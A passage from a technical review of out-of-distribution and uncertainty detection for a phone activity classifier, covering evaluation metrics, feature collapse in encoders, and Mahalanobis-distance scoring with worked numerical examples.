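Suppose a classifier labels 740 of a new person's 1,000 windows correctly. The table compares three invented detectors.

| Detector | Right, accepted | Right, flagged | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, flagged | Uncertainty accuracy | Accuracy on accepted windows |
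|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 740 | 0 | 260 | 0 | 74.0% | 74% |
| Flags 200 at random | 592 | 148 | 208 | 52 | 64.4% | 74% |
| Flags 200, half of them errors | 640 | 100 | 160 | 100 | 74.0% | 80% |

The last detector is useful, since removing the windows it flags raises accuracy from 74% to 80%. But it gets the same score as a detector that does nothing.

Ma, Rai and colleagues (2024), in *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, criticize PAvPU because even random flags produce some agreement, and how much depends on the classifier's accuracy. They propose a corrected measure, the surplus, based on how much accuracy rises when the system keeps only the accepted predictions. Random flags give a surplus of zero. In one of their tests on street scenes, patches at the edges of objects had the highest agreement score of any category, 0.847,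 but a surplus of −0.004, so the uncertainty there was no more informative than random flags.

### Reading the results again

The metric works well on the unseen class because every prediction there is wrong, so a is zero and the score equals the share of windows flagged. Latent distance flagged 70% of the running data, reconstruction error 77% and dropout 21%. Dropout's low figure is unsurprising because a network can repeat the same wrong label on every pass.

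In Balditsyn and colleagues' table, the distance method finds 70% of an unseen activity with a threshold meant to reject 1% of familiar data, which is a good result by most standards. They nevertheless write that the method "fails entirely" on a new class, because the classes are not fully separated in the latent space. The seven-point gap between this method and reconstruction error may not be meaningful either. They computed reconstruction error over sequences of 16 × 8 frames because shorter ones gave noisy values, and a longer stretch of signal makes detection easier for any method.

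The test was also easy. Balditsyn and colleagues held out running because of its "distinct separation from others in the embedding space", which is hard to reconcile with their explanation of why distance fails. The 70% is best read as the detection rate for a favourable class. Stair-climbing would probably be much harder to detect if it were held out while walking stayed in.

The scores in the validation column are about 80%, which contradicts the classifier's reported accuracy. Balditsyn and colleagues state that this accuracy exceeds 95% on the validation set, and each threshold flags about 1% of that set by construction. A single method should therefore score at least 95 − 1 = 94%, even if every flag falls on a correct prediction.

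Either the accuracy or the flagging rate must therefore differ from what the paper states. If accuracy was above 95%, each method flagged at least 14% of the validation data. If each method flagged 1%, the three scores imply an accuracy between 79.6% and 80.6%. The second explanation seems more likely because an accuracy near 80% fits all three methods and the cascade, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. The paper also gives the ratio of training to validation data, but not whether the data was split by person. If windows were split at random, even the validation accuracy would overestimate accuracy on new people.

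This matters for the unseen subject, where the scores lie between 71% and 74%. Balditsyn and colleagues describe the distance method as effective here and report that the new person's data is clearly separated in the latent space. But a detector that flags nothing would get a score equal to the classifier's accuracy on that person. If accuracy on familiar people is near 80%, a fall to 74% on a new person would be ordinary, and all three methods could have produced their scores while flagging very few windows. Dropout has the highest score for the unseen subject and flagged the fewest running windows, which is consistent with that explanation. With only one held-out person, even a clear result would be weak evidence about other people.

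On HHAR, the unseen dataset, latent distance scores 30 points higher than dropout. Both scores start from the same classifier accuracy, so the two methods together must have flagged at least 30% of the windows, but the table doesn't show which method flagged them. If accuracy on HHAR was 40%, dropout could have flagged almost nothing while distance caught many errors. If it was 70%, distance could have flagged almost nothing while dropout rejected many correct predictions. The lower accuracy is more plausible because activity recognisers usually do badly on a new dataset. In that case, distance would be a useful detector on HHAR.

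### Figures that would settle the doubts

Most of these questions need only two more numbers per test set: the classifier's accuracy and the share of windows that each method flagged. Rearranging the formula gives the share of windows that were both flagged and wrong:

w = (UA − a + f) / 2.

The published score of 72.99% for latent distance on the unseen subject could describe two different detectors. If accuracy was 75% and the detector flagged 10% of windows, it caught 16% of the errors and rejected 8% of the correct predictions. If accuracy was 60% and it flagged 30%, it caught 54% of the errors and rejected 14% of the correct predictions. Most developers would prefer the second detector.

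Readers could also use these counts to calculate the two probabilities that Krishnan and Tickoo list among their measures: how often the classifier is right when the detector accepts its output, and how often the detector flags wrong outputs. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026), a study of a network that reconstructs 3D scenes, reports the same pair. It holds that correct but uncertain predictions are acceptable and should not count against a model. That suits a system in which a false alarm does little harm. For a phone that prompts its owner to recalibrate after each flag, the report should also include the share of correct predictions flagged.

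All of these figures depend on the threshold. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026), which studies a model that outlines objects in images, notes that PAvPU can be low on shifted data just because the model assigns high uncertainty everywhere. It adds an AUROC for errors, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. This stayed above 0.7 even on datasets where PAvPU was low. The equivalent for the phone is one AUROC comparing wrong with right predictions within each test set, and another comparing running with the known activities.

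The false-alarm rate needs to be measured separately, on known activities by people whose data was not used for training or for setting the threshold. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether the 70% detection rate for running comes with a false-alarm rate of 1% or 15%. The evaluation also lacks results for the other seven RealWorld activities and the other 14 people, each held out in turn.

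## Training the encoder: which information it keeps and which it discards

A latent-space detector can flag a difference only if the encoder preserves it. If the encoder gives running and brisk walking the same feature vector, no distance formula or threshold can separate them. Researchers call it feature collapse when an encoder maps different inputs to nearly the same latent point. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) cites it as a reason latent distances may fail to show that an input is unfamiliar.

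High accuracy does not rule out feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares networks on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. One network showed this problem, producing strongly correlated features for both classes, but its test accuracy was as good as the others'.

### Why a classifier drops what its labels do not need

Developers usually train a classifier by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network gives the correct label a higher probability. Keeping information about which device produced a signal lowers this loss only if the device helps to predict the label.

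*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a linear model. Each input is *x* = *ya* + *s*, where *y* is +1 or −1 depending on the class, *a* is the direction that separates the classes, and *s* is variation unrelated to the label. The encoder multiplies *x* by a matrix *A*, and training penalises large weights. Weights that respond to directions other than *a* increase the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best *A* can ignore those directions. If a new device shifts the input by *δ*, at right angles to *a*, the features change by *Aδ*, which is close to zero.

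Suppose a phone's encoder receives two numbers, the strength of movement (+1 for walking, −1 for sitting) and the sensor's constant offset. Weights of 3 and 0 give a squared penalty of 9. Weights of 3 and 0.5 give 9.25 and predict the activity no better, so training favours the first pair. A new device with an offset of 5 then produces the same features as the old one.

The argument also requires the nuisance variation in the two inputs to be unrelated. If the same vibration disturbed both, the network could use the second input to cancel the noise in the first, so keeping both would be useful.

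Other parts of training can remove information too. *Beyond the Class Subspace* mentions augmentation, which alters training examples at random so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. Rotating the sensor axes at random makes the classifier less sensitive to the phone's orientation, but probably also removes some information about where the owner carries it.

Layers that shorten the signal can also cause collapse, according to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), a study of image networks. If a layer keeps every second sample of a 50 Hz signal, a 20 Hz vibration becomes indistinguishable from a 5 Hz one, unless an earlier filter has separated them. This could matter for a detector that relies on high-frequency vibrations to detect a new device.

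### Neural collapse

When training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training data, the features often approach a regular pattern called neural collapse. *MahaVar* (2026), which credits the discovery to Papyan and colleagues, describes these properties:

- The spread within each class shrinks towards zero, so every walking window lands near the mean of the walking windows.
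- The class means form a simplex. Measured from their common centre, they have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible. Three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) add that the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

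A simplex of C points spans C − 1 dimensions. RealWorld has seven activities when running is left out, so a fully collapsed classifier would place its training windows at seven points in a six-dimensional part of the latent space. If the features had 512 dimensions, familiar data would not vary along the other 506. Complete collapse requires long training, but *MahaVar* notes that the pattern starts to appear earlier, across many architectures and tasks.

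Training an encoder to form tight clusters may help or harm a detector. Small deviations stand out more when clusters are tight, but a difference that the encoder has discarded produces no deviation to detect.

Harun and colleagues compared layers of one image network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using four datasets of unseen classes. More collapsed layers were better for OOD detection (r = 0.77), but their features were less useful for learning new classes (r = −0.60). The detector used the energy score, which combines the logits, so the result may not apply to detectors that measure distance in the latent space. Later layers also differ from earlier ones in ways other than collapse, so the correlations may not be due to collapse alone.

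Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found the opposite with a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. Ray trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, an extra penalty that pulls each feature vector towards its class centre. Adding CenterLoss raised accuracy slightly, from 93.11% to 93.40%, but lowered the average AUROC over three OOD datasets from 0.9483 to 0.9366.

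That difference is weak evidence, because Ray trained the version without CenterLoss only once. Five runs with CenterLoss had average AUROCs between 0.9209 and 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so chance could easily produce a difference of 0.0117.

The result for unseen classes is more convincing. A final stage of Ray's detector trained on photographs of house numbers and on random noise, which also make up two of the three OOD test sets. The third contains CIFAR-100 classes that the detector never trained on. On that set, the AUROC was 0.9079 without CenterLoss and averaged 0.8930 over the five runs with it, with a standard deviation of 0.0039. The result without CenterLoss is from a single run on one familiar dataset, but a gap of almost four standard deviations is worth following up.

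Ray suggests that CenterLoss shrinks the space between clusters or distorts the covariance that the Mahalanobis distance uses. The study did not test either explanation separately.

### The theorem on domain features

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, a classifier trained on a single domain discards all information about that domain. A domain here is a kind of data with a common source or appearance, such as chest X-rays or satellite images.

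The theorem uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero when A and B are independent. Let the input x consist of domain features x_d, which identify the domain, and class features x_y, which determine the label y. The encoder turns x into a representation z. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

1. The domain and class features are independent, so I(x_d; x_y) = 0.
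2. The representation is sufficient. It contains everything in the input that helps to predict the label, so I(x; y | z) = 0.
3. The representation is minimal. Among the sufficient ones, training finds one that minimises I(x; z) − βI(z; y), where β sets how much prediction counts relative to compression.

The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0, meaning the representation z contains no information about the domain features x_d. In the proof, the encoder is deterministic, so I(x; z) equals the entropy H(z), the amount of information in the representation. Every sufficient representation contains the same amount of information about the label, so the second term of the loss is constant and only H(z) matters. Encoding only the class features can achieve the smallest H(z) possible for a sufficient representation. Adding domain features increases H(z), and domain features alone do not predict the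 label.

For example, suppose walking and sitting are equally common, and the owner carries the phone in the left or right pocket equally often, whatever the activity. The activity and the pocket each take one bit to record. An encoder that records both has a loss of 2 − β, while one that records only the activity has a loss of 1 − β, so the ideal encoder discards the pocket information.

Each assumption can fail on a real phone. If people usually cycle with the phone in a backpack and walk with it in a pocket, placement helps to predict the activity, so training can favour an encoder that keeps this information. *Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges that ordinary training may not produce a minimal representation, for instance when a network has many more parameters than it needs.

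To cover partial compression, the paper uses Fano's inequality, which relates information to the lowest possible error rate. For two equally likely domains, the inequality becomes

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I,

where e is the rate of errors in guessing the domain, H_b(e) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability e, and I is the information that the representation carries about the domain. With 0.5 bits, the error rate must be at least 11%. With 0.1 bits, it must be at least 32%.

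This calculation applies the inequality to a mixture of familiar and new domains, but the theorem concerns the training data alone. If all training recordings came from one device model, the mutual information between device and features would be zero for any encoder, even one that copied its input. The theorem therefore does not determine how features will respond to a device absent from training. It is more informative about properties that vary within the training data, such as the pocket in the example.

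The experiments do not close this gap. *Domain Feature Collapse* states that they neither measure I(x_d; z) directly nor prove that it is zero. Instead, the paper uses how well detectors separate domains to infer a lower limit on this information, since good separation requires the information to be present. Several detectors separated domains poorly on single-domain images, but this can also mean that they use the information badly.

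### Measuring how much has collapsed

The same authors' 2026 paper describes a geometric version, domain-sensitivity collapse, that developers can measure. It starts from the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much the familiar data vary in each direction. Let μ be the overall mean, μ_c the mean of class c, and p_c that class's share of the data. The covariance splits into two parts:

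S_total = S_between + S_within

S_between = sum over classes of p_c (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ

S_within = sum over classes of p_c × (covariance of the features within class c)

The total spread of the latent features, S_total, has a between-class part and a within-class part, S_within. The between-class part describes the spread of the class means and has at most C − 1 independent directions, where C is the number of classes. S_within describes the spread around those means and shrinks to zero in neural collapse. The within-class share is the total variance in S_within divided by the total variance in S_total.

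Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that carry appreciable variation. Let q_i be the fraction of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. Then

effective rank = exp(−sum of q_i ln q_i).

The effective rank is 4 if four directions each carry 25% of the variance, but about 1.2 if one carries 97% and the other three carry 1% each.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* reports both measures for a network with 2,048 features, trained separately on eight image datasets.

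| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Rank divided by classes | Within-class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.86 | 0.9% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 0.88 | 2.8% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 1.06 | 7.2% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 65.1% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 6.5% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 13.17 | 77.2% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 61.58 | 89.5% |

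In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, as expected if nearly all variation separated the classes. The yoga dataset is a partial exception because its effective rank is low but 65% of the variance lies within classes, so a developer should check both effective rank and within-class variance.

The paper attributes the higher ranks for waste and rocks to greater visual variety within each class. Dataset size may also contribute, since the yoga, waste and rock datasets have between 1,245 and 2,310 training images, while each of the others has at least 14,625. An activity recogniser's rank could fall anywhere in the range of these datasets' ranks, because one person's walk is repetitive but walks vary greatly between people.

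### The bound on distance scores

*Beyond the Class Subspace* then derives a limit on how well distance can detect a new domain. It splits each feature vector z into a part along the class directions, which are the few directions with the most variance, and a remainder r. The squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared distances in these two parts.

Suppose the remainder r has an average squared length of at most τ² for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It then adds at most 4τ² to the average squared distance. The paper concludes that if unfamiliar inputs also differ from familiar ones by only ε along the class directions, the two distributions of nearest-neighbour scores differ by at most ε + 4τ². This difference is the average amount by which the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

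The 4τ² term is correct for squared distances but too small for the unsquared distances that a kNN detector uses. For example, if familiar features have no remainder and unfamiliar ones have a remainder of length 0.1, their distances can differ by 0.1, although 4τ² is only 0.04.

Even a correct limit of this kind would not prove that detection fails. If all familiar inputs scored between 0 and 0.01 and all unfamiliar ones between 0.02 and 0.03, the distributions would differ by only about 0.02, but the AUROC would be a perfect 1. Detection depends on how large the gap is relative to the spread of familiar scores. The paper calls its bounds diagnostic and does not claim that they are tight.

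The Mahalanobis distance should do better, because it gives more weight to directions in which familiar data barely vary. In practice, developers add a small constant to the covariance to keep the calculation stable, which limits this extra weight. According to the paper, Mahalanobis distance also fails if the remainder is small enough for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Information that survives outside the class directions

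Measurements in the same paper suggest the loss is usually partial. In the six datasets with low effective rank, unfamiliar images had a larger average remainder than familiar ones in 28 of 30 data splits. In the waste and rock datasets, the same was true in all 10 splits. The features therefore still responded to unfamiliar images in directions the classes did not use, although the averages do not show how much the remainders of individual familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped.

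Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* that ordinary distance masks this signal. They split the features into a high-variance part and a remainder, computed a nearest-neighbour distance in each, and rescaled both distances by their usual spread on familiar data before combining them. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, this lowered FPR@95 from 31.3% to 2.3% when the unfamiliar data were handwritten digits, and from 36.8% to 26.7% on average over seven OOD datasets.

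However, the digits are not clear evidence of a signal hidden in the remainder. The energy score uses the logits, which depend mainly on the class directions, and it had an FPR@95 of only 0.01% on the same classifier. Splitting the features also made detection worse on some data, raising an ImageNet classifier's FPR@95 from 64.9% to 74.5% on one set of difficult images.

In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) removed the component of each input's features along the predicted class's weight vector, then studied the direction of the remainder instead of its length. For familiar members of each class, the remainder tended to point in a characteristic direction, which unfamiliar inputs matched less well. The difference was statistically significant in all five combinations of network and dataset.

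Their leftover part excludes only one class's direction, so it still contains differences between the other classes and is larger than the remainder in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. The result shows that logits miss useful information, but not that this information lies outside all the class directions. NeCo, a detector described in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), provides a more direct test of that. It computes the fraction of a feature vector's length that lies in the main directions of the familiar data, and flags inputs with a low fraction.

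### Encoders trained without activity labels

An encoder trained by reconstruction has to keep whatever helps rebuild the signal. To fill in hidden frames of a walk, the masked autoencoder of Balditsyn and colleagues needs the rhythm of the person's stride and the direction of gravity, which depends on how the phone sits in the pocket. It probably also needs some properties of the device, such as a constant offset. Purely random sensor noise is less useful to keep, because the visible frames do not help predict it.

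Such an encoder does not necessarily separate the activities. Walking with the phone in a pocket may produce a signal more like that of climbing stairs with the phone in the same pocket than that of walking with it on the arm. The latent space may then group windows by placement first and activity second. That would help a detector flag a new placement, but windows from a new activity in a familiar placement could be encoded close to windows from known activities.

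Image encoders show this trade-off. *Beyond the Class Subspace* tested DINOv2, an encoder trained on varied images without labels, with its weights fixed. A Mahalanobis detector on its features had to flag only about 1% of familiar images to catch 95% of images from other domains, but 81% to catch 95% of images from held-out classes in the same domain. *Domain Feature Collapse* attributes the second result to the fact that a satellite image of an unseen type of land still looks like a satellite image.

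Fine-tuning can remove the advantage. As DINOv2 was trained further with labels from a single domain, its effective rank fell and its errors on other domains generally rose. A developer who wants to detect new devices therefore has a reason to freeze a pretrained encoder and train only the classifier on top, as Balditsyn and colleagues did.

Adding reconstruction to a classifier's training may not be enough to preserve features that do not help classification. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-100, and some of these features still collapsed completely. It also found that forcing an encoder to keep colour, which was irrelevant to recognising digits, reduced performance on coloured digits.

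### Preserving distances between inputs

Another approach limits how much the encoder can shrink or stretch distances. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* describes this as a bi-Lipschitz constraint:

K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ distance between the features of x₁ and x₂ ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂).

The lower limit, with K_L above zero, prevents different inputs from being mapped to the same features. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

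Networks with residual connections can satisfy the constraint. Each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x, giving f(x) = x + g(x). If g's outputs are never more than half as far apart as its inputs, the block shrinks distances by at most half. Engineers control how far apart g's outputs can be with spectral normalisation, which rescales the weights of each layer.

In practice the guarantee often fails. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* notes that most studies get better results when they allow g to stretch distances by a factor greater than 1, which removes the lower limit. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features, can stretch distances by a factor of about 12. Residual connections may still help without the full guarantee, since they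 accounted for most of the reduction in collapse in the 2023 study.

The constraint also requires a sensible measure of distance between inputs, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) warns that this is difficult to choose for high-dimensional data. If two recordings of the same walk start half a stride apart, one has peaks where the other has troughs. Compared sample by sample, they may differ more than a walk and a slow jog that are in step. An encoder that preserved this distance would keep information about where in the stride each recording starts, which is useless for detection.

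### Choosing the training task

If the labels determine what an encoder keeps, different labels on the same data should produce different detectors. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested this on fetal ultrasound. They trained 160 classifiers on one collection of 8,963 images, covering four tasks, eight ways of measuring uncertainty and five random starts. All used the same basic network. The tasks were to identify:

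- the part of the fetus shown (abdomen, brain, femur or thorax)
- the scanner model
- the type of ultrasound image
- the mother's body-mass-index group

The first set of OOD images showed the same four body parts but came from other hospitals, some with less advanced scanners. The networks trained to identify the scanner detected these images best with almost every uncertainty method. The second set showed other views of the fetus. The networks trained on body parts were clearly the best at detecting those from the original source, but the scanner networks were slightly better on those from another hospital, perhaps because some of the images came from different probes or settings.

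Wong and colleagues also used each uncertainty score to decide when to withhold the body-part classifier's answer. The scores from the body-part networks generally worked better for this, even on the shifted images that the scanner networks detected best. A change in image quality did not always cause an error, so a network sensitive to scanners could reject images that the classifier would have classified correctly.

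The study is useful because only the labels changed. But most of its uncertainty methods use the classifier's outputs, and only two measure how close an input's features are to the training data, so the study provides indirect evidence about distance in latent space.

For the phone, the results suggest training the encoder on labels related to the shift the detector should catch. Also learning to recognise device models should make the encoder more sensitive to a new device, and learning to recognise people should make it more sensitive to a new owner. Sensitivity to a new owner is a disadvantage if the detector should accept anyone whose activities the classifier labels correctly.

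Adding devices to the training data may not have this effect by itself. If people performed every activity equally often on every device, knowing the device would still not help predict the activity, so training on activity labels alone would not reward a classifier for keeping information about the device.

### Checks to run on an encoder

A developer can check for collapse before choosing a distance score. To do so, they need familiar windows that the encoder did not train on and, if possible, a few recordings of each shift the detector should flag.

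1. Compute the effective rank and the within-class share. An effective rank close to the number of activities, with a within-class share of a few percent, suggests severe collapse. It is worth repeating the calculation on earlier layers, because Harun and colleagues report that collapse varies between layers. In Ray's study, leaving out an earlier layer lowered the AUROC on house numbers from 0.916 to 0.899 but hardly changed it on unseen classes, though each figure comes from one run.
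2. Change one property of a familiar window and measure how far its features move. For instance, rotate the axes by 30 degrees or add a constant offset. If the features move much less than the usual distance between neighbouring familiar windows, a distance detector will probably miss that change.
3. Compare the remainder outside the class directions for familiar and shifted recordings. Look at the whole distribution as well as the average, since a few extreme windows can raise an average.
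4. Train a linear classifier on the frozen features, as Balachandran did, to separate familiar recordings from shifted ones. Test it on separate recordings. For a new device or placement, compare windows of the same activity, because otherwise the classifier may only be separating walking from sitting.

The fourth check is most informative alongside the detector's own result.

| Linear classifier separates the shift | Latent distance detects it | Likely explanation | What to try |
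|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The features and the score both respond to the shift | Keep the encoder |
| Yes | No | The information is present, but the score gives it little weight | Another distance score |
| No | Yes | Shifted inputs surround the familiar ones, so no flat boundary separates them | Keep the distance score |
| No | No | The encoder has probably discarded the difference | An earlier layer, another encoder or another training task |

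In the second row, the developer should first rule out a leak like the one Balachandran found. In the last row, a more flexible classifier may still find a difference that the linear one missed. If the flexible classifier also fails, a new distance score is unlikely to help. The developer should repeat all four checks after any fine-tuning, since the encoder may have lost information even if its accuracy has improved.

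## Scoring distance in the latent space and setting the threshold

Once the encoder is fixed, the detector reduces each feature vector z to one score and compares it with a threshold. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more unusual input, although many papers reverse the sign.

A made-up two-dimensional latent space shows how much the choice of score matters. Two known activities have means at (0, 0) and (10, 0). Around each mean, the features follow a Gaussian with a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.01 vertically, so both clusters are long and thin. The detector scores four unfamiliar inputs. Two come from new classes, one inside the first cluster and one halfway between the clusters. The other two are recordings of the first activity, one from a new person and one from a new sensor.

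| Input | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Squared Mahalanobis, 1 added to each variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New class at (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| New class at (5, 0) | 5 | 6.25 | 6.3 (flag) | 5.0 |
| New person at (3, 0.3) | 3.0 | 11.25 (flag) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| New sensor at (0, 1) | 1 | 100 (flag) | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| Threshold | 5.2 | 9.21 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

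Each threshold is the value that 99% of familiar points stay below when the score uses their own class mean.

### Distance to the nearest centre

The simplest score is the one Balditsyn and colleagues use. The k-means algorithm assigns each training vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the centres settle. The score is the distance to the nearest centre m_j:

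s(z) = min over j of ‖z − m_j‖.

This treats a given distance as equally unusual in every direction and around every centre. In the example, familiar points often lie 2 units from the mean horizontally but almost never 0.3 units from it vertically. The new sensor is ten standard deviations from the mean, yet its distance is only 1. The threshold has to allow for the horizontal spread, so the detector flags none of the four inputs.

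The same problem arises between clusters. If sitting windows stay within 0.1 of their centre and walking windows lie up to 5 from theirs, a single threshold near 5 will miss almost any change in sitting. Adding centres can help by dividing a long cluster into shorter pieces.

### Mahalanobis distance

The standard Mahalanobis detector, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), has four steps:

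1. Compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class.
2. Subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these deviations.
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each class mean: d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).
4. Take the smallest of these distances as the score.

The original method also altered each input slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class, and combined the scores from several layers. Most later detectors use only the features just before the last layer.

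*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the squared distance as a sum over the principal directions of Σ. Each direction contributes l²/λ, where l is the deviation in that direction and λ is the variance. The new person's score is 3²/4 + 0.3²/0.01 = 2.25 + 9 = 11.25. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, 99% of squared distances fall below 9.21, so the detector flags the person. It also flags the sensor, which scores 100, but accepts both new classes.

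All four decisions are wrong if the detector is meant to flag unseen classes, but the two flags are right if it is meant to flag any change in distribution. No threshold can separate the class at (1, 0) from the familiar points, because 88% of them are farther from their class mean than it is.

The score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian and that all classes share the same covariance. Sun and colleagues tested the features of an image classifier for normality, and every class failed. The distance can still rank inputs usefully when the assumption fails, but a theoretical threshold such as 9.21 no longer gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

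### Errors in the covariance

The example uses exact variances, but a real detector must estimate them, and a covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 separate entries. Small errors in the smallest variances affect the distance most, because the distance divides by them.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, drew training and test points from the same Gaussian and fitted the covariance to the training points. As the number of dimensions grew, the test points appeared increasingly far away. With d dimensions and n training points, the average squared distance of the training points is exactly d, whatever their distribution. For new points from the same Gaussian, it is approximately

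d / (1 − d/n).

With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 points, the averages are 2,000 for training points and about 3,330 for new ones, so a threshold set on the training points would flag nearly every familiar input. Setting the threshold on separate data fixes the false alarms, but the noise in the distances still hides small shifts. In the simulation, the distances of test points overlapped almost completely with those of OOD points whose mean was 8 standard deviations away. With 50,000 training points the two groups separated better, and at a shift of 32 standard deviations the estimation error no longer mattered.

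If there are fewer training points than dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) studied this with a text classifier that had 768 features and only five training examples per class. Estimating the covariance from 60 examples gave an AUROC of 0.850. Estimating it from about 30,000 examples, with the classifier still trained on five per class, raised the AUROC to 0.989, so the encoder was already adequate.

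Most of that improvement came with the first 400 examples. But a 768-dimensional covariance estimated from 400 examples still has no inverse, so the missing inverse cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps most of the variation in the features was in a few directions, which 400 examples were enough to estimate.

### What regularisation hides

Engineers usually stabilise the estimate by regularising it. Shrinkage mixes the covariance with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

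Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + α v I,

where v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates α from the data. Talur and colleagues used a fixed α of 0.1 and, with five examples per class, raised the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.902 on one set of requests to a voice assistant. With ten examples in each of 150 classes, the sample exceeded the number of dimensions and shrinkage made no difference.

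There are other ways to avoid dividing by tiny variances. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), which detects defects in industrial images, describes setting a minimum for the variances and adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. *ReMaD* (2026) leaves out directions with almost no variance, on the grounds that the distance would mostly magnify noise there.

All of these can hide a real shift. Adding 1 to each variance in the example gives 5 and 1.01, so the new sensor's score drops from 100 to 1/1.01, or about 1. The threshold falls only to 5.3, so the detector accepts the sensor. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 would also hide the shift: the vertical variance becomes 0.21 and the sensor scores 4.8, below a recalculated threshold of about 7.0. Leaving out the vertical direction would reduce the sensor's score to zero.

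A developer therefore needs to know whether a low-variance direction contains noise or evidence of a shift. One check is to estimate its variance on two separate halves of the familiar data. If the estimates agree, the developer has less reason to regularise that direction heavily. Balachandran describes the opposite problem, in which the useful signal lies in high-variance directions and the Mahalanobis distance scales it down, as with the class at (5, 0). Shrinkage only partly corrects this.

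### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues propose subtracting a second distance, d_0, which uses the mean and covariance of all the training data with the class labels ignored:

s(z) = min over c of [d_c(z) − d_0(z)].

Up to a factor and a constant, this is a likelihood ratio comparing how well the nearest class and a single Gaussian for all familiar data fit the input. A direction that does not separate the classes has about the same variance in both models, so its contribution cancels.

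This reverses the decisions in the example. The overall mean is (5, 0), and the horizontal variance rises from 4 to 29 because it now includes the gap between the classes, while the vertical variance stays at 0.01. The sensor's vertical deviation adds 100 to both distances, so it cancels when they are subtracted. Most of the new person's score cancels too. The class at (5, 0) lies at the overall mean, so it keeps its full score of 6.25 and the detector flags it.

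The hidden assumption is that shifts in directions shared by all classes don't matter. This is reasonable for detecting new classes but not for catching a faulty sensor.

Ren and colleagues tested the idea on a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the unseen classes. The two datasets differed in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions added similar amounts to the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images, which obscured the difference. The relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. With a vision transformer pretrained on other images, it raised the AUROC by 13 points before fine-tuning on the familiar data, but afterwards the ordinary distance was slightly better (0.944 against 0.931). Fine-tuning had probably removed many of the irrelevant directions. In general, subtracting d_0 does not remove all of them. Li and colleagues found that irrelevant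 directions lowered the ordinary distance's AUROC by over ten points on average.

### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The length of a feature vector can also distort the score. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that in many image networks the length varies far more than it would under a Gaussian with a shared covariance. Some classes have long, widely spread features and others have short, tightly grouped ones. The shared covariance averages over both groups, so it overestimates the spread of the short features and makes deviations among them look small.

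In one such network, inputs with short feature vectors got low scores whether they were familiar or not. This helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept plain black images, which produce little activity in the network. A phone sensor that outputs a constant value might escape detection for the same reason.

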